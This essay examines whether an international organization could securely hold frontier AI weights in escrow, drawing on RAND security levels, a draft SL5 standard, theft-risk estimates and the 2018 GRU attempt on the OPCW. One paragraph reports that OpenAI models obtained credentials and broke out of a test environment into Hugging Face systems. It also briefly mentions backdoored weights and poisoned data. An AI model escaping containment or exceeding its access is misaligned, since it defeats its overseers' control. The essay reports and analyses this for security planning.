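# Cyberattacks on International Organizations and Whether Such Bodies Could Guard Frontier AI Weights

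## What it would mean for an international organization to hold AI model weights

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence ask countries to accept limits on developing the most advanced models in return for the use of models built elsewhere. If such a model runs only on the supplier's computers, the supplier can switch it off, so a state may want a third party to hold a copy. An international organization is the obvious candidate, but it might not be able to keep the copy safe. Hackers broke into UN offices in Geneva and Vienna in 2019 and into Red Cross servers in 2021–22, and in 2018 the Dutch authorities stopped a Russian military intelligence team outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

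The fear of being cut off has a recent basis. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company switched both models off worldwide because it had no quick way to tell foreign users from domestic ones. Companies and public bodies in countries allied to the United States got no notice, and their contracts gave them no recourse. DW reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, but users abroad could not have known on 12 June how short the cutoff would be. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile.

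Treaty negotiators can offer access to AI models in return for commitments. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, proposes a narrow binding agreement on extreme risks, such as loss of control over frontier systems (the most capable models at a given time) and their misuse for biological or cyber attacks. It argues that no such agreement will attract broad support unless it also provides access. A promise of access that can be revoked is a weak offer in return for a binding commitment. A custodian, which holds a copy of the model on behalf of others, could make the promise harder to revoke. If the custodian keeps the copy sealed and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, the arrangement is called escrow. Software buyers already use escrow to have a third party hold a program's source code in case the vendor goes bankrupt.

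### The weights, and why theft is permanent

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which encode what it learned in training. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights can run the model.

The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, so the best guide is an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the file. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says in *Kimi K3* that its July 2026 model has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight that makes 5.6 terabytes, and at half a byte, a common form of compression, 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports the same sizes for the successor model, and Willison (2026) put the Kimi K3 download at 1.56 terabytes. These figures suggest that a leading model's weights are on the order of a few terabytes. The compressed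 version fits on an ordinary portable hard drive, and the drives needed for a model ten times larger would fit in a rucksack.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. RAND (2024), the American research organization, lists only two things a thief would still need: computing power to run the model, which it estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

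Once model weights are stolen, the owner cannot effectively recover them, because anyone with a copy can easily make more. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A company can replace a flawed model that runs on its own machines, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out, but it cannot fix copies held by others, who can also train them further for harmful purposes. After most data breaches, the victim can take steps such as resetting passwords or reissuing cards. The owner of a stolen model has no equivalent remedy, though governments can still restrict the chips needed to run it.

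A stolen model loses its commercial and military advantage as better models appear, so for those reasons a custodian might need to guard each model's weights for only a few years, perhaps less. The danger does not fade as quickly, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon when it was new can still do so after newer models have overtaken it.

The case for custody also depends on the supplier keeping the model private. RAND notes that securing specific copies has no value once a developer has published the weights, and a state worried about access can then download one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several, but these models lag behind the best closed ones. They cite a British and American government assessment that tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe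 outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of twenty tasks. Escrow would be for these more capable closed models, which are also the ones most worth stealing.

### A sealed copy and a running copy

"Holding the weights" can mean two very different jobs. One is storing a sealed copy, which requires drives, a vault, a way to check that the file is intact, and a few trusted people. The custodian can keep the copy behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside, and open the vault only to deposit or release a model.

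Running a model for users requires specialised chips, electricity, engineers, and someone watching for misuse. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how a user got Kimi K3 working on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. The weights alone took up about 103 of the 141 gigabytes of memory on every chip. A service for the ministries, hospitals and companies of dozens of member states would need many more servers than this small installation, and staff working around the clock.

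It would also be much harder to protect. RAND observes that commercial models generally have to be available online, which limits how far anyone can isolate them. A model can also break out of isolation. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in July 2026 several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A body that ran a frontier model would have to contain the model as well as protect it from theft.

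Escrow therefore looks like the cheaper and safer choice, but it gives the state less than it may expect. When the weights are released, the state still needs computers to run them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A country with no chips of its own would have to rent them, quite possibly from companies in the country that had just cut it off. The deposited weights also become outdated. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July 2026 and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, and a custodian serving a supplier at that pace would take in a new model every three or four months. Each release also creates another holder, whose security then matters as much as the custodian's. Escrow therefore probably works better as a deterrent, by making a cut-off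 pointless, than as an everyday source of supply.

### Who has proposed it

*International AI Institutions*, a review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the many proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models, including joint research and the distribution of benefits or access. Few of the proposals specify who would physically hold the weights.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes the plan closest to escrow. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite network. Nine founding members would own most of it: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52%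 of the votes and half the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and, if technically feasible, give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This is meant to guard against American defection, such as seizing the data centres once AGI exists.

With nine founders, the two-thirds threshold is six, so the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any four founders could keep them locked. A spy agency would likewise have to obtain six parts instead of one. But this protects the weights only while they are locked, and a data centre needs them in usable form to answer users. Forethought's plan also gives the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. This is a check on a dominant partner, but a small state that fears being cut off may see it as giving nine leaders that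 power instead of one.

Other proposals would concentrate the work in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) calls for a single secure facility, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, arguing that safety research needs the time a monopoly would give it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that might pass its models to licensed bodies and publish their weights once better models existed. The Oxford Martin group and Uppsala University (2026) argue that mid-sized economies should pool computing power, energy, data and talent to build their own frontier models. That would end their dependence on a foreign supplier, but the partnership would have to guard weights that several governments had a claim to.

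A more modest idea is to share computing power and leave the weights where they are. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests that states or multilateral organizations could create a common pool of computing power and grant access to it by agreed criteria. The paper presents shared access partly as an inducement, because a state might accept safety rules in order to get it. It also lists a provider's ability to grant, adjust or withdraw access as an advantage of cloud computing. A state asking for escrow wants to escape that control, and the paper warns that powerful states could use such sharing for coercion.

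The security objection to all these schemes is that each additional holder gives thieves another target. Forethought concedes that more participants could make security harder than in a purely American government project, although it thinks government involvement might improve on private companies' security. Its draft treaty requires that models be impossible to steal, even with state-level cyberattacks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that licensed recipients would need extremely strong security. As an alternative to international custody, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers confining weights to the data centre that trained them, or to a few others, so that inspectors would know everywhere the model could run. It says this works only if security can defeat insiders from the country that operates the data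 centre.

The objection is strong but not decisive. If a custodian protected its copy as well as the supplier protects the original, the extra risk might be worth accepting for an agreement that states would join. With weaker protection, a competent attacker would target the custodian instead of the supplier. The custodian therefore needs security at least as good as the supplier's, and better if the supplier is not secure enough.

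### The organizations that might do it

International organizations differ a good deal in who controls them. The UN Secretariat is the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, with large offices in New York, Geneva, Vienna and Nairobi, and the General Assembly sets its budget. Specialised agencies such as the World Health Organization are also part of the UN system, but each has its own treaty, members and finances, and they largely manage their security separately.

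Other bodies carry out a particular agreement among states. The OPCW applies the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Both send inspectors into member states and handle information those states regard as secret. The IAEA has also taken on something close to escrow. Rauf (2015) describes its agreement with Kazakhstan to set up a bank of low-enriched uranium, which the agency would own and operate to assure countries of a supply of reactor fuel. The comparison makes guarding AI weights look somewhat easier than it would be, because an inspector can measure how much uranium is missing after a theft, whereas a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place.

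Unlike the other organizations discussed here, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private association under Swiss law, governed by an assembly of Swiss citizens. The Geneva Conventions still give it a role in war, and many states grant it immunities like those of an intergovernmental body. No government sits on its board. The OPCW is made up of member states, and Russia was one of them when its officers came to attack the network. A custodian created by treaty would probably also include some of the states most likely to steal the weights.

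### What security means here

Specialists divide information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when an intruder copies the weights. Integrity fails when someone alters them, for example by substituting a version that behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. Availability fails when people entitled to use the model cannot, as in June 2026, when customers around the world lost access to Anthropic's models without anyone stealing or damaging the weights.

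RAND's work on weights covers confidentiality but not integrity or availability. Its five-step scale runs from SL1, protection against amateurs, to SL5, protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A custodian has to manage all three properties together, and they conflict. For example, a second vault on another continent guards against fire or seizure but gives thieves a second target. Escrow adds a risk to integrity because the supplier might deposit a damaged file or a weaker model. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, can show only that the file has not changed since it arrived. Someone has to run the model to establish that it was the right file.

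Intruders often enter through a software flaw that the victim has left open, even though the software's maker has already issued an update, called a patch, to fix it. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a CVE number, so investigators can say exactly which one the intruder used. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services. An organization can hire a red team to imitate real attackers and find these gaps first.

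After breaking in, an intruder looks for valuable data and copies it out, a step called exfiltration. The time between entry and discovery is the dwell time, and for weights it may be the most important number in an incident report. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to notice or prevent, which holds if the thief copies the weights quickly. But copying 1.4 terabytes of weights over a thirty-day dwell time requires a little over four megabits per second, less than many streamed films use, and an organization that does not watch its outgoing traffic closely could miss it.

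An air gap removes that route but leaves the physical ones. In a close-access operation, attackers work near the target, for instance from a parked car within range of its wireless network. They can also recruit someone who already has access. The main defence against that is vetting, which means investigating a person's background and loyalties before granting access.

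## How much security frontier weights need

For its 2024 work on protecting weights, RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods that could help someone steal a model. A method made the list if the researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them knew of cases that had never become public. The list includes exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, picking up the electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment, and seizing the building by military force. It also includes exploiting extra copies of sensitive data that are less protected than the original, which applies directly to custody of weights.

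Strong defences in one of these areas do not make up for a gap in another, because an agency that cannot break into the network can target a technician instead.

RAND divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches a security level to each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, reproduces the definitions.

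| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort behind one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login; a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person |
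| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the flow of outgoing data; encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation; supervised access for everyone |

Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs because stopping either takes about the same investment. An insider has far less money than a gang but can already log in. SL2 offers no protection against insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level.

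The security level a custodian needs depends on who would want the weights. By RAND's estimate, the most capable states can mount more than a hundred operations of the fourth class a year, but they reserve the fifth class for a handful of priorities. A leading American model in an international vault would very probably justify a fourth-class operation. It might also justify a fifth-class one, especially if it could automate AI research or help design weapons. SL4 therefore looks like the minimum for a new frontier model, and SL5 the minimum for one that could shift the balance of power.

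RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but the upper levels are less exact than they look. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also thinks it may be understating the threat, since most of the major state attacks its experts knew about never became public. It mostly assumes that the thief is foreign. Securing the weights is much harder if the local intelligence service is willing to operate at home, which matters for an international body because it must have its seat in some country.

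In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It stressed that no off-the-shelf product can protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A sealed copy avoids that problem, and RAND's SL5 benchmark already puts weights that are not serving users on a fully isolated network. But the custodian would still need hardware and software from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers of security, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence.

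### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit whose technical group includes about 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre operators. It is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into something engineers can build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as version 0.1, is a preliminary draft that covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

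The threat model is RAND's fifth class of attacker, the 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion, who can also use access their state has built up over decades. The draft is written mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. It aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality.

Every system that handles a protected model is on an air-gapped network. Within that network, the weights stay in enclaves, each confined to a single building, where only tested and signed software can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeated every other measure would still need an impractically long time to get the weights out. This limit depends on the model being far larger than the answers it produces. Anyone who needs to move the weights must carry them on encrypted drives.

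A custodian that keeps drives in a vault would find this the easiest part of the standard to meet, but a custodian that ran the model for ministries and hospitals in other countries could not meet it, because the draft provides only for use inside the organization and forbids outside connections.

Thiergart and colleagues take their building requirements from the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Such a room has no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, shielding against radio signals, and interlocking double doors that prevent anyone from entering on someone else's badge. The racks that process protected models need further shielding that cuts emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Under the draft, the organization's own security chief certifies the building. The task force has not settled whether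 this gives real assurance compared with accreditation by a government. An international organization has no government of its own to accredit the building, and its members may not trust one another's inspectors.

The machine requirements concern the AI chips, which can compute only with unencrypted weights. The draft therefore calls for chips that can protect the weights even when an intruder controls the rest of the computer. Current products don't meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks. Buyers have to persuade chip makers to add such features years in advance, before the design is final, and a small custodian would have little influence. A vault without chips avoids these requirements, except when someone runs a deposited model to check that it is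 the right one.

Supply-chain security covers whatever the organization brings in from outside. The draft calls for an inventory of suppliers, X-ray inspection of critical components and tests on a sample of chips before acceptance. It also calls for holding new data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, because text or code can carry hidden instructions that corrupt a model. No screening method yet stops a sophisticated attacker. A custodian would not train models, so it would take in much less data than a developer, but each deposit would still bring in terabytes of someone else's files.

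Personnel security is the least settled part. The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Candidates complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those for the top two levels are also interviewed. The organization rescreens its most trusted staff every 13 months. A private employer can use only the sources the law allows it to use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such vetting can ever be enough against this attacker, or whether governments must help through classified contracts, shared information or new legislation. They also have no agreed way to screen non-US citizens, who would make up most of the staff of almost any international organization.

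Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates in the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars and the involvement of several US agencies. Nevo adds that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. A vault for sealed copies would cost a small fraction of what full-scale facilities would, but the cost of guards, vetting and inspections would not fall in proportion to the cost of hardware.

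Even a well-funded custodian would rely on American help. The draft builds on American standards throughout, and the strongest encryption devices it mentions are available only to the US government and its contractors. To reach SL5, a custodian might need close cooperation from the US government, even though some of its members would have joined to reduce their dependence on the United States.

### What AI companies achieve now

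SL5 is a target for the future, and the fair comparison for a custodian is with what developers manage today.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document, explains that Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that string together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets that higher bar. Its document lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six, so an outsider cannot tell how well they work. In RAND's terms this is roughly SL3, with a gap on insiders.

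Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to become harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and as it closes off other ways of copying a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Suppliers are already a weak point. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They could use the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks but did not reach the weights.

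Anthropic's published plans are cautious. In its safety roadmap as of May 2026, the company aims for a high degree of protection against most attackers, and for a broad set of security improvements by July 2027. It doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within the next one to two years, although isolation is the core of the SL5 draft. That doubt presumably concerns the networks researchers use every day to develop models, and a vault is much simpler to isolate.

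Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry than it commits to on its own. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends SL4 for all developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic thinks some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety plans, the recommendations range from about SL2 to about SL4, with SL4 reserved for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. The newsletter interprets OpenAI's less specific plans as SL2 or slightly better. These are plans, and outsiders have few ways to check them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026)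 found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in the May 2025 talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their laptops. This outside estimate is informal and more than eighteen months old, but it fits what Anthropic reported in 2026.

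A custodian at SL3 would therefore be about as secure as the better developers are today, and one at SL4 would be more secure. A state that could steal weights from an SL3 custodian can probably already steal them from the developer, which weakens the security case against custody. That case would become stronger if developers reached SL5 by 2029 and the custodian was still at SL3, because the custodian would then be by far the easiest place to steal the same model from.

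### What a second copy adds

Even a custodian with better security than the developer adds to the risk, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period the developer's copy has a 0.2 probability of theft and the custodian's has a 0.1 probability, and that the two events are independent. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. Both copies stay safe with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so adding the custodian raises the probability that a thief gets at least one copy from 0.20 to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

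In general, if *d* is the probability of theft from the developer and *c* the probability of theft from the custodian, the second copy adds *c* × (1 − *d*) to the total risk. If both probabilities are 0.2, the total is 0.36. If the developer cuts its own risk to 0.02 while the custodian stays at 0.1, the total is 0.118, almost six times the developer's risk alone. A custodian therefore adds the least risk when the developer's security is poor, and its own security has to improve as the developer's does.

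Assuming that the two thefts are independent is convenient but doubtful. The same flaw in a widely used product could expose both copies at once, or an agency that had stolen the weights from one holder might not bother with the other. The assumption makes little difference in this example. The total would be 0.20 if every theft from the custodian coincided with one from the developer, and 0.30 if the two never coincided.

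The number of holders matters more. If the custodian released the weights to five states, each as secure as the custodian, the probability that at least one of the seven copies leaked would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.57. The calculation also counts several thefts as no worse than one, although it may be worse for two rival states to have the model than for one.

The risk also grows over time. If 0.2 and 0.1 are yearly probabilities, the developer alone has a 0.49 probability of losing its copy within three years. With a custodian holding a second copy, the probability that at least one of the two copies is lost rises to 0.63. But a model stays at the frontier for much less than three years.

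### How the requirement falls with age

Stealing a model gives the thief an advantage only if it is better than the models anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October.

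On these figures, a model placed in the vault on its release day would be worth a state's best efforts to steal for perhaps three to seven months. After that, a comparable open model would be available for free. The custodian could reasonably hold the newest one or two models at SL4 or SL5, move older ones down to SL3, and eventually protect the oldest mainly against damage and tampering. The same reasoning applies to old weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, since guarding them achieves little once an open model offers the same help.

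One reason to lower the level slowly is that benchmark scores average over many abilities, so an open model can match a closed one overall while lacking the ability that makes the closed one dangerous. The lag between closed and open models also depends on companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, older weights would keep their value for longer, though not indefinitely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could reproduce a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing. They also point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model, and a technique may stay useful after the model is out of date.

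Accepting only models that are several months old might make a custodian's job easier, but the deposit would lose its value to the state it is meant to reassure at about the same rate. Escrow helps that state only to the extent that the deposited model is better than the best open one. If open models trail by six months and the custodian receives each model three months after release, the deposit offers an advantage for three months. If open models trail by only three months, the deposit offers no advantage.

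In one case, an old copy of a model is still valuable to a user but would be of little use to a spy agency. A hospital or ministry may have built and tested its systems around that model, and replacing it at short notice, even with an equally capable one, could be expensive and risky. A custodian that promised only to keep existing services running could hold such copies at SL3 or below, but it would leave its members without the newest models if the supplier cut them off.

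## The Russian attempt on the OPCW in The Hague, 2018

In 2018 the OPCW had 193 member states, and its inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 96% of the chemical weapons those states had declared. It also investigates suspected chemical attacks, and two of its inquiries that April mattered a great deal to Russia.

One inquiry concerned a poisoning in England. On 4 March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. British analysts identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and the OPCW checked and confirmed their finding. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) states that the OPCW issued statements about the inquiry on or about 11 and 12 April.

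The other inquiry was in Syria, Russia's ally, where a suspected chemical attack killed at least 40 people in the town of Douma on 7 April. The OPCW was not yet trying to identify the substance when the Russian team came to The Hague, although a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2018), says it was. The UK Government's *Minister for Europe statement* describes the OPCW only as due to analyse the attack, and Verdict reported later that April that OPCW inspectors were still waiting in Damascus after someone shot at the UN security team sent ahead of them. The OPCW was already investigating older Syrian cases. According to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), its investigators concluded in reports issued by July that sarin and chlorine were very likely used in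 Ltamenah in 2017, and that chlorine was likely used in Saraqib in February 2018.

### Four days in The Hague

The Dutch government made the operation public on 4 October 2018. The Ministry of Defence's military intelligence service, the MIVD, released a 35-page presentation, *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018), with an unusual number of photographs. An indictment that US prosecutors published the same day gives the dates.

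Four GRU officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on 10 April. One of them still had the receipt for his taxi to the Moscow airport that day, from a street at the rear entrance of his unit's headquarters. The arrival date of 4 April in Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* is therefore almost certainly a mistake. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov were hackers from the GRU's Unit 26165, and Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin had come to support them. All four had diplomatic passports, with almost identical serial numbers according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). An official from the Russian embassy took them through customs, and they checked into a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters.

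On 11 April Sotnikov and Minin hired a Citroën C3, and the team set up its equipment in the boot. The next day the four men checked into a second hotel, also next door to the OPCW. On Friday 13 April they parked the car beside the OPCW's grounds with the boot facing the building. An antenna under a jacket in the boot was aimed at the headquarters, and the team could control it from a laptop or over a 4G mobile connection.

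The MIVD intervened at about 4.30 that afternoon, after the men had switched the equipment on. The men tried to destroy their phones and left the equipment behind. They were carrying €20,000 and $20,000 in cash, and had taken their rubbish with them when they left their hotel room. Major General Onno Eichelsheim, the head of the MIVD, said nobody had breached the OPCW's security.

The Dutch put the men on a plane to Moscow the same day. According to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an analysis on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, this was not a formal expulsion, though press reports often call it one. The blog suggests that the Dutch chose not to arrest the men because a trial would have drawn attention to intelligence work, and because governments hope to get their own spies back in the same way. The government kept the case secret for almost six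 months. The defence minister explained in a letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), that naming the officers would make it harder for them to work abroad again.

### What the seized equipment revealed

Investigators worked out where the team had been from the Wi-Fi networks recorded on its equipment. Serebriakov's devices contained a photograph of him at the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro and had connected to hotel networks in Lausanne in September 2016, during a World Anti-Doping Agency conference, and in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017. The British government said that the operation in Malaysia was aimed at the investigation into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and that its targets included the attorney general's office and the police.

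The team's next target was the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland, which analysed samples for the OPCW, including the Salisbury poison. On 9 April, the day before the team flew to Amsterdam, someone had used Serebriakov's equipment to search online for the laboratory. The four men also had train tickets to Bern for 17 April.

The operation in Lausanne is the best guide to what might have happened in The Hague. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, Morenets and Serebriakov broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting the conference and used it to compromise the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official. Their colleagues then used the official's login details to enter the agency's network in Canada. They stayed there until at least 24 October 2016, about five weeks after the hotel break-in, when the agency took its network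 offline. The GRU later published documents from this and other sports bodies under the name of an invented activist group, and altered some of those it had taken from the World Anti-Doping Agency. A custodian of AI weights would have to worry about both theft and tampering.

The indictment charged seven GRU officers, including all four from the operation in The Hague, with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. All seven lived in Russia, so a trial is unlikely, and the charges have not been proven in court.

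Russia denied the allegations, which foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called "big fantasies". The ministry said the men were technicians sent to test the cyber security of Russian diplomatic missions. NL Times' *Spies in Netherlands for "routine trip", Russia says* (2018) reported that foreign minister Sergei Lavrov called the trip routine. The tickets to Bern fit this account, since Russia has an embassy there. It is harder to see why someone checking the embassy's network would hide an antenna under a jacket and point it at the OPCW. The evidence comes from three allied governments and no court has tested it, but it is specific, and the Russian account leaves most of it unexplained.

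The team's aim is not publicly known. Dutch officials said they were unsure whether the operation was connected to the Salisbury inquiry, and Eichelsheim said the equipment did not show whether it was. The train tickets and the search for Spiez suggest a connection.

### How a close-access attack gets past internet defences

Organizations usually concentrate their defences where their networks meet the internet, using firewalls to block unwanted traffic, filters to check incoming email, and monitoring software to look for data on its way out. The GRU generally tried to break in over the internet first. According to the indictment, it sent a team abroad when hackers in Russia had failed to steal passwords, or had stolen passwords that did not give access to the right files. This probably happened at the OPCW too. An earlier attempt to trick OPCW staff with fraudulent emails had failed, according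 to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

Attackers can get around those defences through Wi-Fi because the signal reaches beyond the building's walls. In a common form of the attack, a device in the attackers' car broadcasts the same network name as the real one. A laptop in the building connects to the device because its signal is stronger, and the attackers can then read or alter what passes between the laptop and the real network. If an employee enters a password, the attackers can record it and log in as that employee. Serebriakov's backpack contained a WiFi Pineapple, a device sold for this kind of work that costs about $100, and the equipment in the car's boot was far more powerful.

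The attackers are then inside the network with a valid password, and nothing they have done has crossed the organization's internet connection. They could also send out what they find over the car's mobile link. The team on the spot normally hands its access to colleagues in Russia, who continue remotely. This gives the organization another chance to catch the intrusion at its internet connection, but by then the intruders look like staff working from home.

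Encrypting the Wi-Fi may not prevent such an attack. The Electrospaces analysis compares the Russian equipment with methods in leaked documents of the US National Security Agency. One method, from a 2010 presentation, redirects a target's web traffic to a server that infects the computer, and it seems to work even on encrypted networks. Eichelsheim said that the MIVD had not previously known the technique the Russians planned to use, but he did not describe it. An organization can make such attacks much less useful by requiring a physical security key as well as a password, and by keeping sensitive systems off Wi-Fi.

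This equipment would be of little use against a sealed copy of model weights, because drives in a vault are not connected to a network and emit no signals while switched off. Even if the thieves reached a connected copy, a mobile link running at 20 megabits per second would need about six and a half days to send 1.4 terabytes, the size of a compressed leading model. But a custodian would also have an office with ordinary Wi-Fi. An intruder there could learn who holds the keys, when the next drives will arrive and which guard is in debt, and use that to plan a theft by other means.

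Staff are also exposed when they travel. In Lausanne, the Canadian agency's official had brought a laptop to the hackers' hotel, so they did not need to go near the agency's offices.

### Who stopped it

The simplest reading of the case is encouraging. A major power sent trained officers to hack an international organization, and they left without gaining access. The Netherlands took its duty as host seriously and acted within three days of the team's arrival.

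However, the MIVD rather than the OPCW stopped the attack, with help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and Britain. Dutch intelligence watched the men as they scouted the area on 11 April, two days before they aimed the antenna at the building, so the warning must have come from somewhere other than the OPCW's network. How the Dutch knew is not public. The Dutch newspaper NRC found that an embassy officer involved in the operation had been calling Moscow constantly, and the Electrospaces blog suggests that someone may have intercepted the calls. An international organization cannot collect that kind of intelligence, so a custodian would have to rely on its host state for it.

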